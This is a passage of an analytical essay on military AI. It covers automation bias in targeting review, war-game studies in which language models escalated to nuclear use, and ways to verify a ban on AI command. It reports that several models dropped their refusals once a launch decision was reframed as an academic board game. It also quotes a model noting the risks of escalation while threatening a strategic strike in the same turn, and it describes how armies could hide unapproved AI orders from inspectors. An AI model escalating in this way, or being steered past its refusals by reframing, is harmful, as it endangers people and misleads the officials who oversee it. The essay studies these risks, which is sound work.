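It's also unclear whether training explains the cadets' advantage. The cadets volunteered, earned a little course credit, and did the task three years after the public did, when AI was far more familiar. Once the researchers separated cadets from the public, neither knowledge of AI nor practice scores predicted who followed wrong advice. Something about West Point or the people it admits seems to help, but the study can't show what.

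Two features of the task make it easier than approving a strike. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the adviser's, whereas an officer at a targeting screen usually sees the machine's proposal before forming a judgment. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which people miss a danger because the machine did not warn them. The staff who expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence before the Minab strike apparently made this kind of error.

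### Soldiers who distrust the software

In the largest recent experiment with military personnel, participants were reluctant to rely on an AI targeting system's advice, the opposite of what critics of AI targeting fear. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a close replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the system's recommendations reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully.

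This is hard to reconcile with the accounts of officers who said they spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think that the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. The experiment and the allegations may also describe different situations, since a participant in an experiment has no superior demanding more targets, no comrades under fire and no long list of names to approve in one night. The allegations about Lavender are largely about such pressure, and the experiment measures what soldiers tend to do without it.

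Other experiments have found that people defer to AI too readily. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues asked people to tell enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation, with a robot as adviser. The robot disagreed with participants at random, yet they still reversed identifications. Making the robot look more human made only a modest difference.

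A third possibility is that soldiers ignore the tools. In 2024 researchers at the University of New South Wales in Canberra showed participants simulated battlefield scenes and asked whether to shoot. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts* describes the software they studied, which detects and labels what is on a screen. *Do AI-enabled decision support systems improve ethical choices on the battlefield?*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, notes that optimists and pessimists both assume personnel will pay attention to such tools, and argues that this assumption "warrants closer scrutiny".

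Senior officers report that their trust in AI is conditional. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. It presented imaginary AI systems that differed in several features at once, to isolate the effect of each. Officers trusted AI more for strategic decisions when its purpose was not lethal, when it was precise, when a human kept some control and when there was international oversight. The survey measured attitudes, and an officer who holds all of them may still approve a bad target when tired.

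The evidence doesn't support the claim that people always defer to machines, or that a trained officer is a reliable safeguard. The same person may distrust the software when a strike would obviously kill civilians and accept its advice when the file looks routine. This otherwise sensible way of dividing attention can miss serious errors, because the file for a school wrongly listed as a military building also looks routine.

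### A thousand proposals in one shift

Suppose ten officers share 1,000 proposed targets in an eight-hour shift. Without breaks, they have 4,800 minutes in total, or 4.8 minutes for each proposal. If 10 percent of the proposals are wrong and the officers catch half of those, they approve 50 wrong targets. The table varies the staffing, time and catch rate. All the rates are invented, and the officers never refuse a correct proposal.

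| Arrangement | Time per proposal | Wrong proposals caught | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten officers, 1,000 proposals | 4.8 minutes | 50% | 50 | 5.3% |
| The same, but the officers have come to trust the software | 4.8 minutes | 20% | 80 | 8.2% |
| Ten officers who must decide at once | 20 seconds | 10% | 90 | 9.1% |
| Fifty officers, 1,000 proposals | 24 minutes | 80% | 20 | 2.2% |
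| Ten officers, 200 proposals | 24 minutes | 80% | 4 | 2.2% |

In the second row, the officers have as much time as in the first but approve 30 more wrong targets, so a minimum review time alone would not be enough. The last two rows show that an army can allow 24 minutes per target by finding five times as many officers or attacking a fifth as many targets. Either change would sacrifice much of the benefit the army bought the software for.

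A second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers make different mistakes. If another officer independently catches half of the 50 errors that remain, 25 get through. If both look at the same screen and the same outdated photograph, the second may catch almost none. If the original ten officers have to do both reviews, they have 2.4 minutes for each.

The catch rate can also mislead. An officer who decided by tossing a coin would stop about half of the wrong proposals, as in the first row, but would also reject about 450 correct ones. In some of those cases, the enemy unit spared would go on to kill someone.

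Officers may catch a smaller share of errors as the software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. Suppose the software improves until only 2 percent of its proposals are wrong, and the officers relax until they catch only a fifth of those. They approve 16 wrong targets per shift instead of 50, but they also stop only four errors instead of 50, so nearly all of the safety comes from the software. If an enemy then feeds the software false data and a fifth of its proposals are wrong, officers who still catch only a fifth of the errors approve 160 wrong targets.

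A ban on AI command can therefore remain in force while commanders stop making the decisions, even as results improve. Nobody would have broken the rule or made a bad choice, and the problem would not show up in casualty figures until the software failed.

An army may also use better software to attack more targets. Decision-support systems increase the scale and speed at which an army can generate and attack lawful targets, according to a 2026 essay from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. This would be true even if every approval were perfect, because reviewers decide whether each target is lawful, not whether the campaign should have 13,000 of them.

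### What language models do when they play leaders

A leader who asks an AI whether to escalate in a crisis cannot check whether its answer is right, as someone could with a target list. The only evidence about what the AI might recommend comes from war games.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early study. In each run, a single language model controlled eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 actions from trade deals to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each combination. They scored every action for severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

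No model significantly de-escalated over the two weeks, even when the game began without a conflict. In that neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never chose to use nuclear weapons, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in at most about 0.2 percent of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without safety training did so about 7 percent of the time. Rivera and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and all five models are now obsolete.

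Newer models have not been more restrained. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one.

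King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports that AI models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. Full strategic war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and the game's accidents twice escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to that level. The models never used any of their eight options for making concessions, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender, even when they were losing. When one side took a nuclear step, the other backed down only a quarter of the time.

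GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the circumstances. In games without a deadline, it seldom used nuclear weapons and lost every match against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won three-quarters of its matches. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other features. Still, a headquarters that tested the model only on crises without a deadline would have concluded that it was cautious, and might then have consulted it in a real crisis when an ultimatum was about to expire.

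Panda and Reddie (2026) reply in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between models provide evidence about models, not about how human leaders behave. They find the escalation unsurprising because the models learn from published literature on nuclear strategy, which is mostly about threats and resolve. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, since deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private, so models are not trained on those doubts.

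League and Dawson (2026), of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, suspect in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the escalation comes from the design of the games. They ran their own game between two nuclear states with a border dispute. When the models set their own goals, they found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson played each version only a few times, and their models wrote their moves freely while Payne's chose from a list, so they don't claim to know which difference mattered.

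The result is less reassuring than it sounds, because a military headquarters always gives its software an objective, and "resolve the dispute on our terms" is close to what a general would type. If the goal rather than the model causes escalation, a safer model won't prevent it.

Changing how a question is framed can also stop a model from refusing to answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which tests whether the language of a prompt affects nuclear choices, found that several models refused when asked directly whether to launch. All nine models took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic board game.

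The models in these games acted as leaders with nobody to overrule them, so the games can't show how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike or how often a human leader would agree. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The games do show that a deadline or one sentence about objectives can reverse what a model recommends, and the leader who reads the recommendation may not know what the staff typed.

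Models' warnings about their own judgment were not much of a safeguard either. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and in the same turn threatened strategic nuclear attack. Such a warning sounds thoughtful, and a tired leader might assume that someone had weighed the risks.

Asking the model again would not help either. League and Dawson point out that every copy of a model has the same biases, so repeating a game makes the result more precise but not more accurate. In some of their Napoleonic war games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the situation on the board, so a leader who asked ten copies of that model would have been advised to invade by all ten.

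Rivera and colleagues foresaw that an AI giving such advice could end up "in charge of decision-making" even if no one transferred authority to it. Leaders in a crisis have too much information to absorb, and they may come to carry out the AI's proposals with minimal deliberation.

### The commander without a machine

People who defend these tools reply that critics compare them with an ideal commander rather than a real one. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a decision Ray Ramos made while leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized them to fire, but they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

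No AI was involved, and Ramos's independent sources agreed with one another. Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. But Ramos opposes letting a machine decide in close ground combat, where people have to infer intent from behaviour.

The reply is right that good tools can improve judgment. In the nine-country experiment, advice helped unsure participants most when they knew a lot about AI. Their accuracy in using it rose from about 50 percent among those who knew least to nearly 70 percent among those who knew most. If the Chinese battalion agent really lets a staff work 43 percent faster, the staff could also use the time saved to check whether the agent was right, though an army in a hurry will be tempted to make more decisions instead.

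But the reply creates a problem for any rule that requires human approval. Suppose software is right about 90 percent of targets and an officer working alone is right about 80 percent. If the officer always follows their own opinion, the approval step lowers accuracy from about 90 percent to about 80. It improves accuracy only if the officer can tell which of the software's proposals to doubt. Lushenko cites research in which people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two did alone, so this ability can't be taken for granted.

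If software became more accurate than any human reviewer, a state that wanted only accuracy would stop requiring human approval. A state that kept the requirement would do so to have someone answerable for the attack, to keep political control of the army, or to give leaders time to stop a war. An officer who merely clicks to approve is answerable only in a narrow legal sense, and the other two purposes require someone who is able and willing to refuse.

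### What makes an approval real

An approving officer needs enough time to find a mistake, and how much time that takes depends on what they have to check. An article in The Cove proposes five questions for a legal officer to ask before an AI-recommended strike, including where the data came from and whether Australia's own rules allow the strike. The questions are good, but in the article's own scene the legal officer has only thirty seconds, or six seconds for each question and its answer. For targets that appear suddenly, a force would have to answer most of the questions in advance.

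The officer also needs information that doesn't come from the system under review. The Cove's first question is whether the target is lawful on evidence held "independent of the AI". A confidence score can't replace that evidence, because software may report 94 percent confidence that a building matches the one in its database when the database is ten years out of date. Headquarters could also copy the aircraft experiments and have an officer judge the raw images before seeing the software's proposal, at least for a sample of targets. That would take longer, but it would show whether the officer still forms a judgment to compare with the software's proposal.

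Refusing a target should be no harder than approving it. The Cove tells readers "You can say no" and appeals to their courage and integrity, but a routine check that requires courage is badly designed. If an officer has to write a paragraph to refuse a target but only press a button to approve it, a tired officer will press the button. Requiring a short reason for either decision would remove that difference. Commanders would also have to stop judging their staff by the number of targets approved. This is harder to achieve, because a general can push for more targets without putting it in writing.

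Finally, the officer has to understand how the system fails. The Cove suggests that the operator read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the name of the model and the source of the data, and that the commander acknowledge each. Targets would carry a flag if an ally had supplied the data or someone had recently updated the model. Explanations from the software may help, as they did in the Israeli experiments, but Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding increased misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. They also warn that an army can undo these safeguards with standing orders that tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Superiors would then have made the decision for the officers who obeyed, even though those officers would not be biased.

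These conditions suit single targets better than whole plans. A general who approves a campaign plan drafted by software accepts hundreds of choices at once, about routes, reserves, timing and what to leave undefended, and can't check each of them. The general can still decide if given alternatives. A headquarters could have a small staff draft one option without the software and present it alongside the software's options, without labelling which is which. If the general never picks the staff's option, either the software plans better or the staff has lost the skill, and an exercise with the software switched off would show which.

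## How could anyone check that a state keeps such a rule?

Arms inspectors have had most success with objects they can count or measure, such as missile silos, which satellites can photograph. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) give another example in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument can measure whether a general or a program decided on an attack.

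The same headquarters software can advise or command. A program might draft orders and hold them until an officer presses a button, but changing one setting could make it send them straight to the brigades. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, described the same problem with drones, where the change could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch". Both are physicists who belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for limits on military robots. Inspecting the code would prove little because an army could load a different version soon after the inspectors left, as Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible*.

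An inspection would also expose secrets. To find out what a headquarters program is allowed to do, an inspector would need to see which units it can reach, what data it receives and which plans it has drafted. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to arms control in general, since monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without endangering the state. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which applies this argument to AI, a technology needs more intrusive checks when its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. A ban on AI command is even harder to check, because the permitted and forbidden uses are both military and can run on the same computer.

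Verification doesn't have to catch every violation. *AI Verification* (2021) quotes Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defense secretary, who wanted it to reveal any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively". That standard is realistic for missiles, which take years to build. But an army could switch its headquarters to automated command on the first morning of a war, and its enemy might lose the battle before noticing. Peacetime checks can therefore detect mainly preparations, and checks after a war come too late to deny the violator its advantage.

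### What American auditors can see

A state's own officials can read files that it would never show a rival, so the most thorough checks are domestic. The earliest of these is a legal review of a new weapon. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties, including China, to review the legality of any new weapon, means or method of warfare. "Method of warfare" might cover headquarters software. The United States is not a party, but the Pentagon's own rules require a similar review. However, the protocol doesn't require states to publish the results, and a weapon can pass a legal review even if no human will decide on each attack.

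The Pentagon's senior review, the main safeguard in Directive 3000.09, deals more directly with human judgment. It requires three officials to approve most autonomous weapons. In March 2019, more than six years after the directive took effect, a spokesperson said that it had not yet required any weapon to undergo the review. Either the military had developed none that needed it, or officials had classified every candidate as exempt, and outsiders couldn't tell which.

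After the 2023 update, the Pentagon stopped giving even that much information. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* describes months of questions about whether any weapon had gone through the process. Officials repeatedly said they couldn't comment on particular weapons, without explaining why. One said at a conference that reviews had started but the details were classified.

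There is a fair argument for keeping the weapons' names secret, because an enemy who learns that a certain drone has passed the review also learns that jamming its radio link may not stop it. But this doesn't justify hiding the totals, since the Pentagon could publish how many weapons it had reviewed, rejected and exempted without naming any of them.

The Pentagon must send Congress an annual report on lethal autonomous weapons, first due by the end of 2025, that lists every system approved under the directive, every waiver and every system under review, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Separate notices of waivers must describe the weapon and give the waiver's expected duration. The defense secretary may put part of such a notice in a classified annex, according to the text on ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws. It isn't publicly clear whether the Pentagon delivered the first annual report.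 Even a complete report could leave out headquarters software and any weapon that officials had classified as semi-autonomous.

Allied governments are another possible check. Gallego asked the Pentagon whether it had briefed allies on autonomous weapons stationed in their territory or passing through it. A host government can refuse the use of its bases, so it has a reason to ask about these weapons and some power to insist on an answer.

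### Fewer testers

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs the Pentagon office that oversees realistic testing of weapons. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. In his memo, quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), he said the office performed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions".

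The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reports in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the testing office's authorized civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The testing office oversaw 265 programs in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025. Although it had a third fewer programs, the number per civilian post rose from about three before the cuts to nearly four after the partial recovery. Some of the remaining staff had to oversee weapons they lacked the expertise to judge. As a result, troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

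Hegseth said the cuts would save $300 million a year. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025) reported that two Democrats in Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, called the cuts "dangerous" in a letter. The proposed two-thirds cut to the office's budget would come on top of them.

The most important question for AI in the GAO's report is whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee classified programs and others too small to count as major programs. Cheap drones and planning software can easily be that small. If the office has to drop work, it will probably keep reviewing the aircraft carriers and fighter jets that the law requires it to examine.

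### An audit of ten AI projects

In October 2026 the GAO published some of the best evidence on whether the Pentagon follows its own guidance on AI. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarizes the audit, for which the GAO surveyed officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. The projects included tools for identifying targets and improving tactical decisions.

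Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's six responsible-AI tenets, which come from a 2021 memo. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The division that teaches the tenets had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

Ten projects can't represent 300, and some of them were at an early stage. The tenets are also guidance, so a project that departs from them breaks no rule. The survey covered only how teams build software, so it doesn't show who made the decision in a real operation. Still, there is no comparable public evidence for any other military power covered here. The survey was possible because the Pentagon had written its principles down, and an auditor can only check projects against a stated standard.

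### Inspectors, courts and reporters

The Pentagon's inspector general can investigate a single strike and read the classified files on it. But the law lets the defense secretary stop an inquiry that needs access to sensitive operational plans, as long as Congress is notified. An inquiry into whether software had in effect commanded a campaign would need that access.

American courts usually decline to judge military decisions in war, but lawsuits sometimes reveal facts by accident. The lawsuit against xAI, for example, revealed the early pace of strikes in Iran.

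Reporters have uncovered more than the courts. Vincent described the internal memo on the Autonomous Warfare Command two days after it was dated, and journalists also produced the fullest public accounts of the Minab strike and of Lavender. But leaks depend on an insider who recognizes a violation and objects to it. An officer whose reviews have shrunk from ten minutes to one minute over a year may not see anything to report.

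A more precise rule would be easier to check. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human to decide before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and exceptions for urgent defence. An auditor could check this from the system's logs, whereas nobody can measure an "appropriate" level of judgment. But the logs would show only how long the person had to decide, not how well they judged the target. Five seconds may prevent a reflexive click, but it isn't enough time to notice a football pitch in a satellite photograph.

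### What can be checked in China

China has internal checks too, but they answer to the body that would have to authorize an AI commander.

| Means of checking | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Public directive on weapons, though not on headquarters software | No known published text that bars AI from command |
| Legal review of weapons | Pentagon rules require it; results mostly secret | A treaty requires it; results mostly secret |
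| Auditors | The GAO works for Congress and publishes reports | Military auditors and discipline inspectors answer to the Central Military Commission |
| Legislature | Committees are entitled to lists of approvals and waivers | No comparable public reporting duty |
| Press | Leaks and independent investigations | The army's newspaper prints what its leaders authorize; outsiders use technical papers and tenders |

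The Chinese checks could still work well against officers. The Party has a strong reason to find out if a brigade commander lets a program issue orders without permission, since that would weaken its control. The Commission's only member besides Xi also comes from discipline inspection. The Party might therefore respond quickly and severely to a violation by an officer, without foreigners ever hearing about it.

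If Xi himself authorized an AI commander, though, no Chinese institution could publicly object. In the United States, the secretary must notify Congress of a new directive, so a change from the top is easier to discover than gradual neglect in a headquarters, which may go unnoticed. American violations are more likely to become public than Chinese ones, and any agreement between the two countries would have to account for this difference.

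### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann give the most detailed proposal for how states could check each other. They want states to prove after each attack that a person ordered it, because they accept that nobody can prove in advance that a drone is unable to attack by itself.

Suppose an operator selects a vehicle and orders a drone to fire. The console records the video that the operator saw, the commands, a camera view of the operator's hands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. The army keeps this record. A sealed recorder, called a glass box because its design is open to everyone, computes a hash of the record. A hash is a short code that no longer matches the record if anyone changes even one bit of it, and nobody can reconstruct the video from the hash. The glass box stores the hash with the time of the command.

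The console then sends the hash to a second glass box on the drone, which separately records when the weapon fires. If the command came before the shot and the drone holds the right hash, the console and drone were in contact at the time. Inspectors from a treaty organization collect the hashes during visits or over a secure link. Months later, when the details no longer matter to the fighting, they ask for the full record of a particular attack, compute its hash again and compare it with the one they collected.

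Altmann suggests that inspectors choose some attacks at random and others because they look suspicious, for example because a drone reacted faster than a person could, or a swarm split into more groups than the available operators could control. Armies already routinely record their remote attacks, so the extra equipment would cost little compared with the drones.

The scheme is clever because no useful secret leaves the army during the war. But a matching hash proves only that nobody changed the record after sealing it, not that the army recorded events honestly. An army could film someone pressing a button because a program prompted them to, or pressing a button connected to nothing. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that proving a particular person gave the command is difficult, and Altmann writes that possible ways of cheating still need systematic study.

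Jamming causes a more practical problem, because a Ukrainian drone that finishes its attack after losing its link can't exchange data with the console when it strikes. The treaty would have to accept the operator's earlier lock on the target as the human decision, and then the record couldn't show whether the drone hit that vehicle or another one. Altmann proposes that drones that destroy themselves send their data back before the attack, but this also needs a working link.

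Their proposed treaty is also much stricter than current practice. It would require a commander to have enough information to judge a target "without relying on machine assessment". Few of Maven's users could meet that condition, since the software sorts the images before anyone looks at them.

### Extending the records to headquarters

Gubrud and Altmann designed the scheme for armed vehicles, but a headquarters could use a version of it. For each order, the headquarters would seal a record of what the software proposed, what the officer changed, how long the officer took and who released the result.

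The headquarters would need to add a long random number to each record before hashing it. Without that number, an enemy who obtained the hash of a short order, such as "move the second battalion to the bridge", could hash thousands of plausible orders and look for a match. The headquarters would also need to hash the parts of a plan separately, because with a single hash it couldn't prove that an officer had approved the plan without also revealing the routes and reserves.

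Inspectors can compare the crater from a drone strike with the records, but an order to keep a brigade in reserve is harder to check because it may leave no outside trace. An army that had secretly put software in command could leave such an order out of its sealed records, and nobody would know it was missing.

### What a random sample can and can't reveal

Inspectors couldn't examine every record of a large war, but they could check a random sample. Suppose that 1 percent of attack decisions lacked human approval and that the records were accurate. Each record drawn would have a 99 percent chance of being in order, so the chance that 100 were all in order would be 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. Inspectors would therefore have about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one violation in 100 records, and about a 95 percent chance in 300.

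| Share of decisions without approval | 100 records | 300 records | 3,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 3% | 26% |

The number of strikes in a war hardly affects these figures. If 130 of the roughly 13,000 strikes in the Iran campaign had lacked approval, a sample of 300 would have had about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. Sampling can therefore detect a widespread practice with little effort.

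Random sampling is unlikely to catch a rare violation, and in military command a single violation can matter most. If software started a war by ordering one attack in a crisis, a random sample of 300 from 10,000 decisions would have only a 3 percent chance of including that order. Inspectors would have to request that specific record. For nuclear launch, there may be only one decision to check, and possibly no surviving inspectors to check it.

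Sampling also fails when records are missing. Suppose an army makes 10,000 decisions, 100 of them without approval, and keeps no record of 90 of those 100. The remaining 9,910 records include only ten violations, so inspectors who sample 300 of them have about a 26 percent chance of finding at least one, down from 95 percent with complete records. If the army leaves out all 100, the chance is zero however many records they examine.

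According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), early nuclear safeguards concentrated on the sites that states had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although all the weapons programs involved came to light or ended before they produced a bomb. One remedy is to check a state's records against a separate count, such as the number of missiles its army has used. If the army has used 5,000 missiles but sealed records for only 4,900, it has to account for the other 100. This works much better for attacks than for command, because orders, unlike missiles, don't have serial numbers or come from factories.

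Finally, the records can be complete and accurate even if the people approving decisions don't review them. Review times and refusal rates would expose the most obvious cases, but an army that expected inspectors to ask for those figures could make the software wait five minutes before enabling the approval button.

Planting errors would be a better test. Airports already insert false images of weapons into X-ray screens to see whether staff notice them. A military auditor could mix 50 wrong targets into an exercise, and if the officers approved 40 of them, their review would have caught only a fifth of the errors. An army could run this test on itself for very little money, but it would be unlikely to show a rival the results, because they would reveal how easily false data could deceive its headquarters.

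### Visiting headquarters

Inspectors could also examine how a headquarters works instead of what it decided. They could ask who may release an order, watch an exercise and count the qualified officers. If a headquarters handles 1,000 proposals a day and claims to spend ten minutes on each, it needs about 167 hours of work a day, or 21 qualified officers on eight-hour shifts. If it has only three, they can't be spending ten minutes on each proposal.

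Staffing figures can expose a false claim in this way, but they can't confirm that a state keeps its rule, since 21 officers may still click without looking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which is about inspecting data centres and chip factories, considers physical inspection usable today but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. A headquarters could also prepare for an inspection by running the exercise with every human approval in place, then change the setting after the inspectors left.

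Altmann proposes requiring states to accept inspections of bases and observers at manoeuvres, as European states did under the now defunct treaty on conventional forces. Observers of AI command would have to watch commanders make decisions, rather than count tanks as they did under that treaty, and no major power has offered to allow this.

### Declarations and intelligence

Declarations require much less of a state. Under the European treaty, governments exchanged photographs of their weapons and figures such as the calibre of a tank's gun. Altmann proposes adding the size of remotely controlled weapons. Without revealing any plans, a state could also publicly declare which command decisions it reserves to people, who takes over if a commander dies, and whether any software can send an order that nobody has released.

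A declaration may be false, but it is still more useful than the present vagueness because a specific false statement is easier to expose. The United States and China have not yet made such declarations. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, describe the results of the two countries' official talks on AI, which began in Geneva in 2024, as modest apart from the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. They suggest a separate official dialogue on military AI. Wilson (2024), in *Biden and Xi’s Statement on AI and Nuclear*, points out that a formal agreement would first have to settle details such as the definition of autonomy.

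Without a rival's cooperation, a state has to rely on intelligence. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann expect intelligence to reveal any forbidden program large enough to be a serious strategic threat. This is plausible for drone swarms, which need large outdoor tests, but much less so for an AI commander, which developers can test in a simulation inside one building. Chinese tenders have shown what the PLA wanted to buy, but not which systems its officers later activated.

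Exercises provide better clues. If units repeatedly react to a change within two seconds and the radio traffic shows no pause for a human decision, software is probably giving the orders. But it might only be carrying out orders that a commander approved in advance, which the ban would allow.

A defector could explain which of the two it was. Most of what outsiders know about Perimeter came from people who had worked on Soviet systems. But defectors can be wrong or have reasons to lie. The Iraqi known as Curveball made up claims about mobile biological laboratories that became part of the American case for war in 2003. A government with a truthful source inside a rival's headquarters may still be unable to use the information publicly without exposing the source.

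### Tools designed for AI treaties

Researchers have published a lot since 2025 on verifying international AI agreements, but most of it concerns the development of very powerful models. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for example, examines how inspectors could track specialized chips to prevent anyone from secretly assembling more computing power than a treaty allows. It considers only the methods' technical feasibility, not objections about sovereignty. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount, use and location of computing power among the properties that inspectors could verify now or soon.

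These methods suit the training of a large model, which fills data centres, but running a finished model takes far less hardware. A program that writes orders for one brigade might run on a few servers in a truck, well below any threshold in a treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats autonomous weapons as a separate subject for international coordination.

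*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), the work closest to the problem of command, proposes a way to record evidence of everything that enters and leaves a group of AI computers, without a processor that both sides must trust. In a headquarters, such a record might show that an order left the machine before any officer's approval came in. But the method doesn't cover undeclared computers. An officer could read an AI-generated order from an undeclared laptop and type it in by hand, and the record would show a purely human decision.

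Some researchers hope to make up for such gaps by combining methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, looks for combinations of methods that cover each other's weak points. An article in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* is more sceptical. It argues that each additional assurance may expose valuable secrets, and that protecting those secrets leaves some uncertainty, which opponents at home then use to demand more assurance. This seems right for headquarters software, because nearly everything an inspector would want to see is secret. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is cautiously optimistic about verifying AI in general, but doubts that tools from industry will protect secrets as well as states demand in arms control.

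### Is an unverifiable promise worth making?

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If that is true even when there is evidence of cheating, a promise that nobody can check looks worse still, because the honest side gives something up and can't show that the other side hasn't. The problem is greater between open and closed states, since an auditor or a reporter might expose an American headquarters that let software command, but would be much less likely to expose a Chinese one.

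Altmann accepts part of this, writing that fear of a rival's cheating can lead even an honest state to cheat. But governments have also used alleged verification problems as a pretext when they didn't want to argue openly against an agreement. Altmann discusses the nuclear test ban treaty, which the US Senate rejected in 1999 after a debate partly about verification. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, then studied the technical questions in two reports, and the United States still hasn't ratified the treaty.

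Defenders of unverifiable promises reply that states regularly respect some rules that have no compliance measures, such as the ban on blinding lasers. Rivals may also choose light monitoring deliberately. In a 2026 book, Jane Vaynman argues that states which have relied on an informal understanding sometimes write it down, with little monitoring, when political change makes the future uncertain. The Lima statement would fit that pattern, since Biden and Xi made it eleven days after Donald Trump won the presidential election. No public evidence shows that the election was their reason.

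Verification matters less when a state would want to keep its promise even if its rival broke it. If China let a program decide on nuclear launch, the United States would not become safer by doing the same, because there would then be two programs that could start a war by mistake. Verification still matters somewhat, since a state that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack may want automatic retaliation, as some Soviet planners did.

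The incentives are different in conventional war, where Wilson argues that automation can give an army a decisive advantage and that no country has reason to give it up. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) think that states could prohibit some military uses of AI if it were clear which uses they had banned and they could verify compliance. Those conditions are reasonable for any promise to give up something a state needs to win a war, but a ban on AI command doesn't yet meet either.

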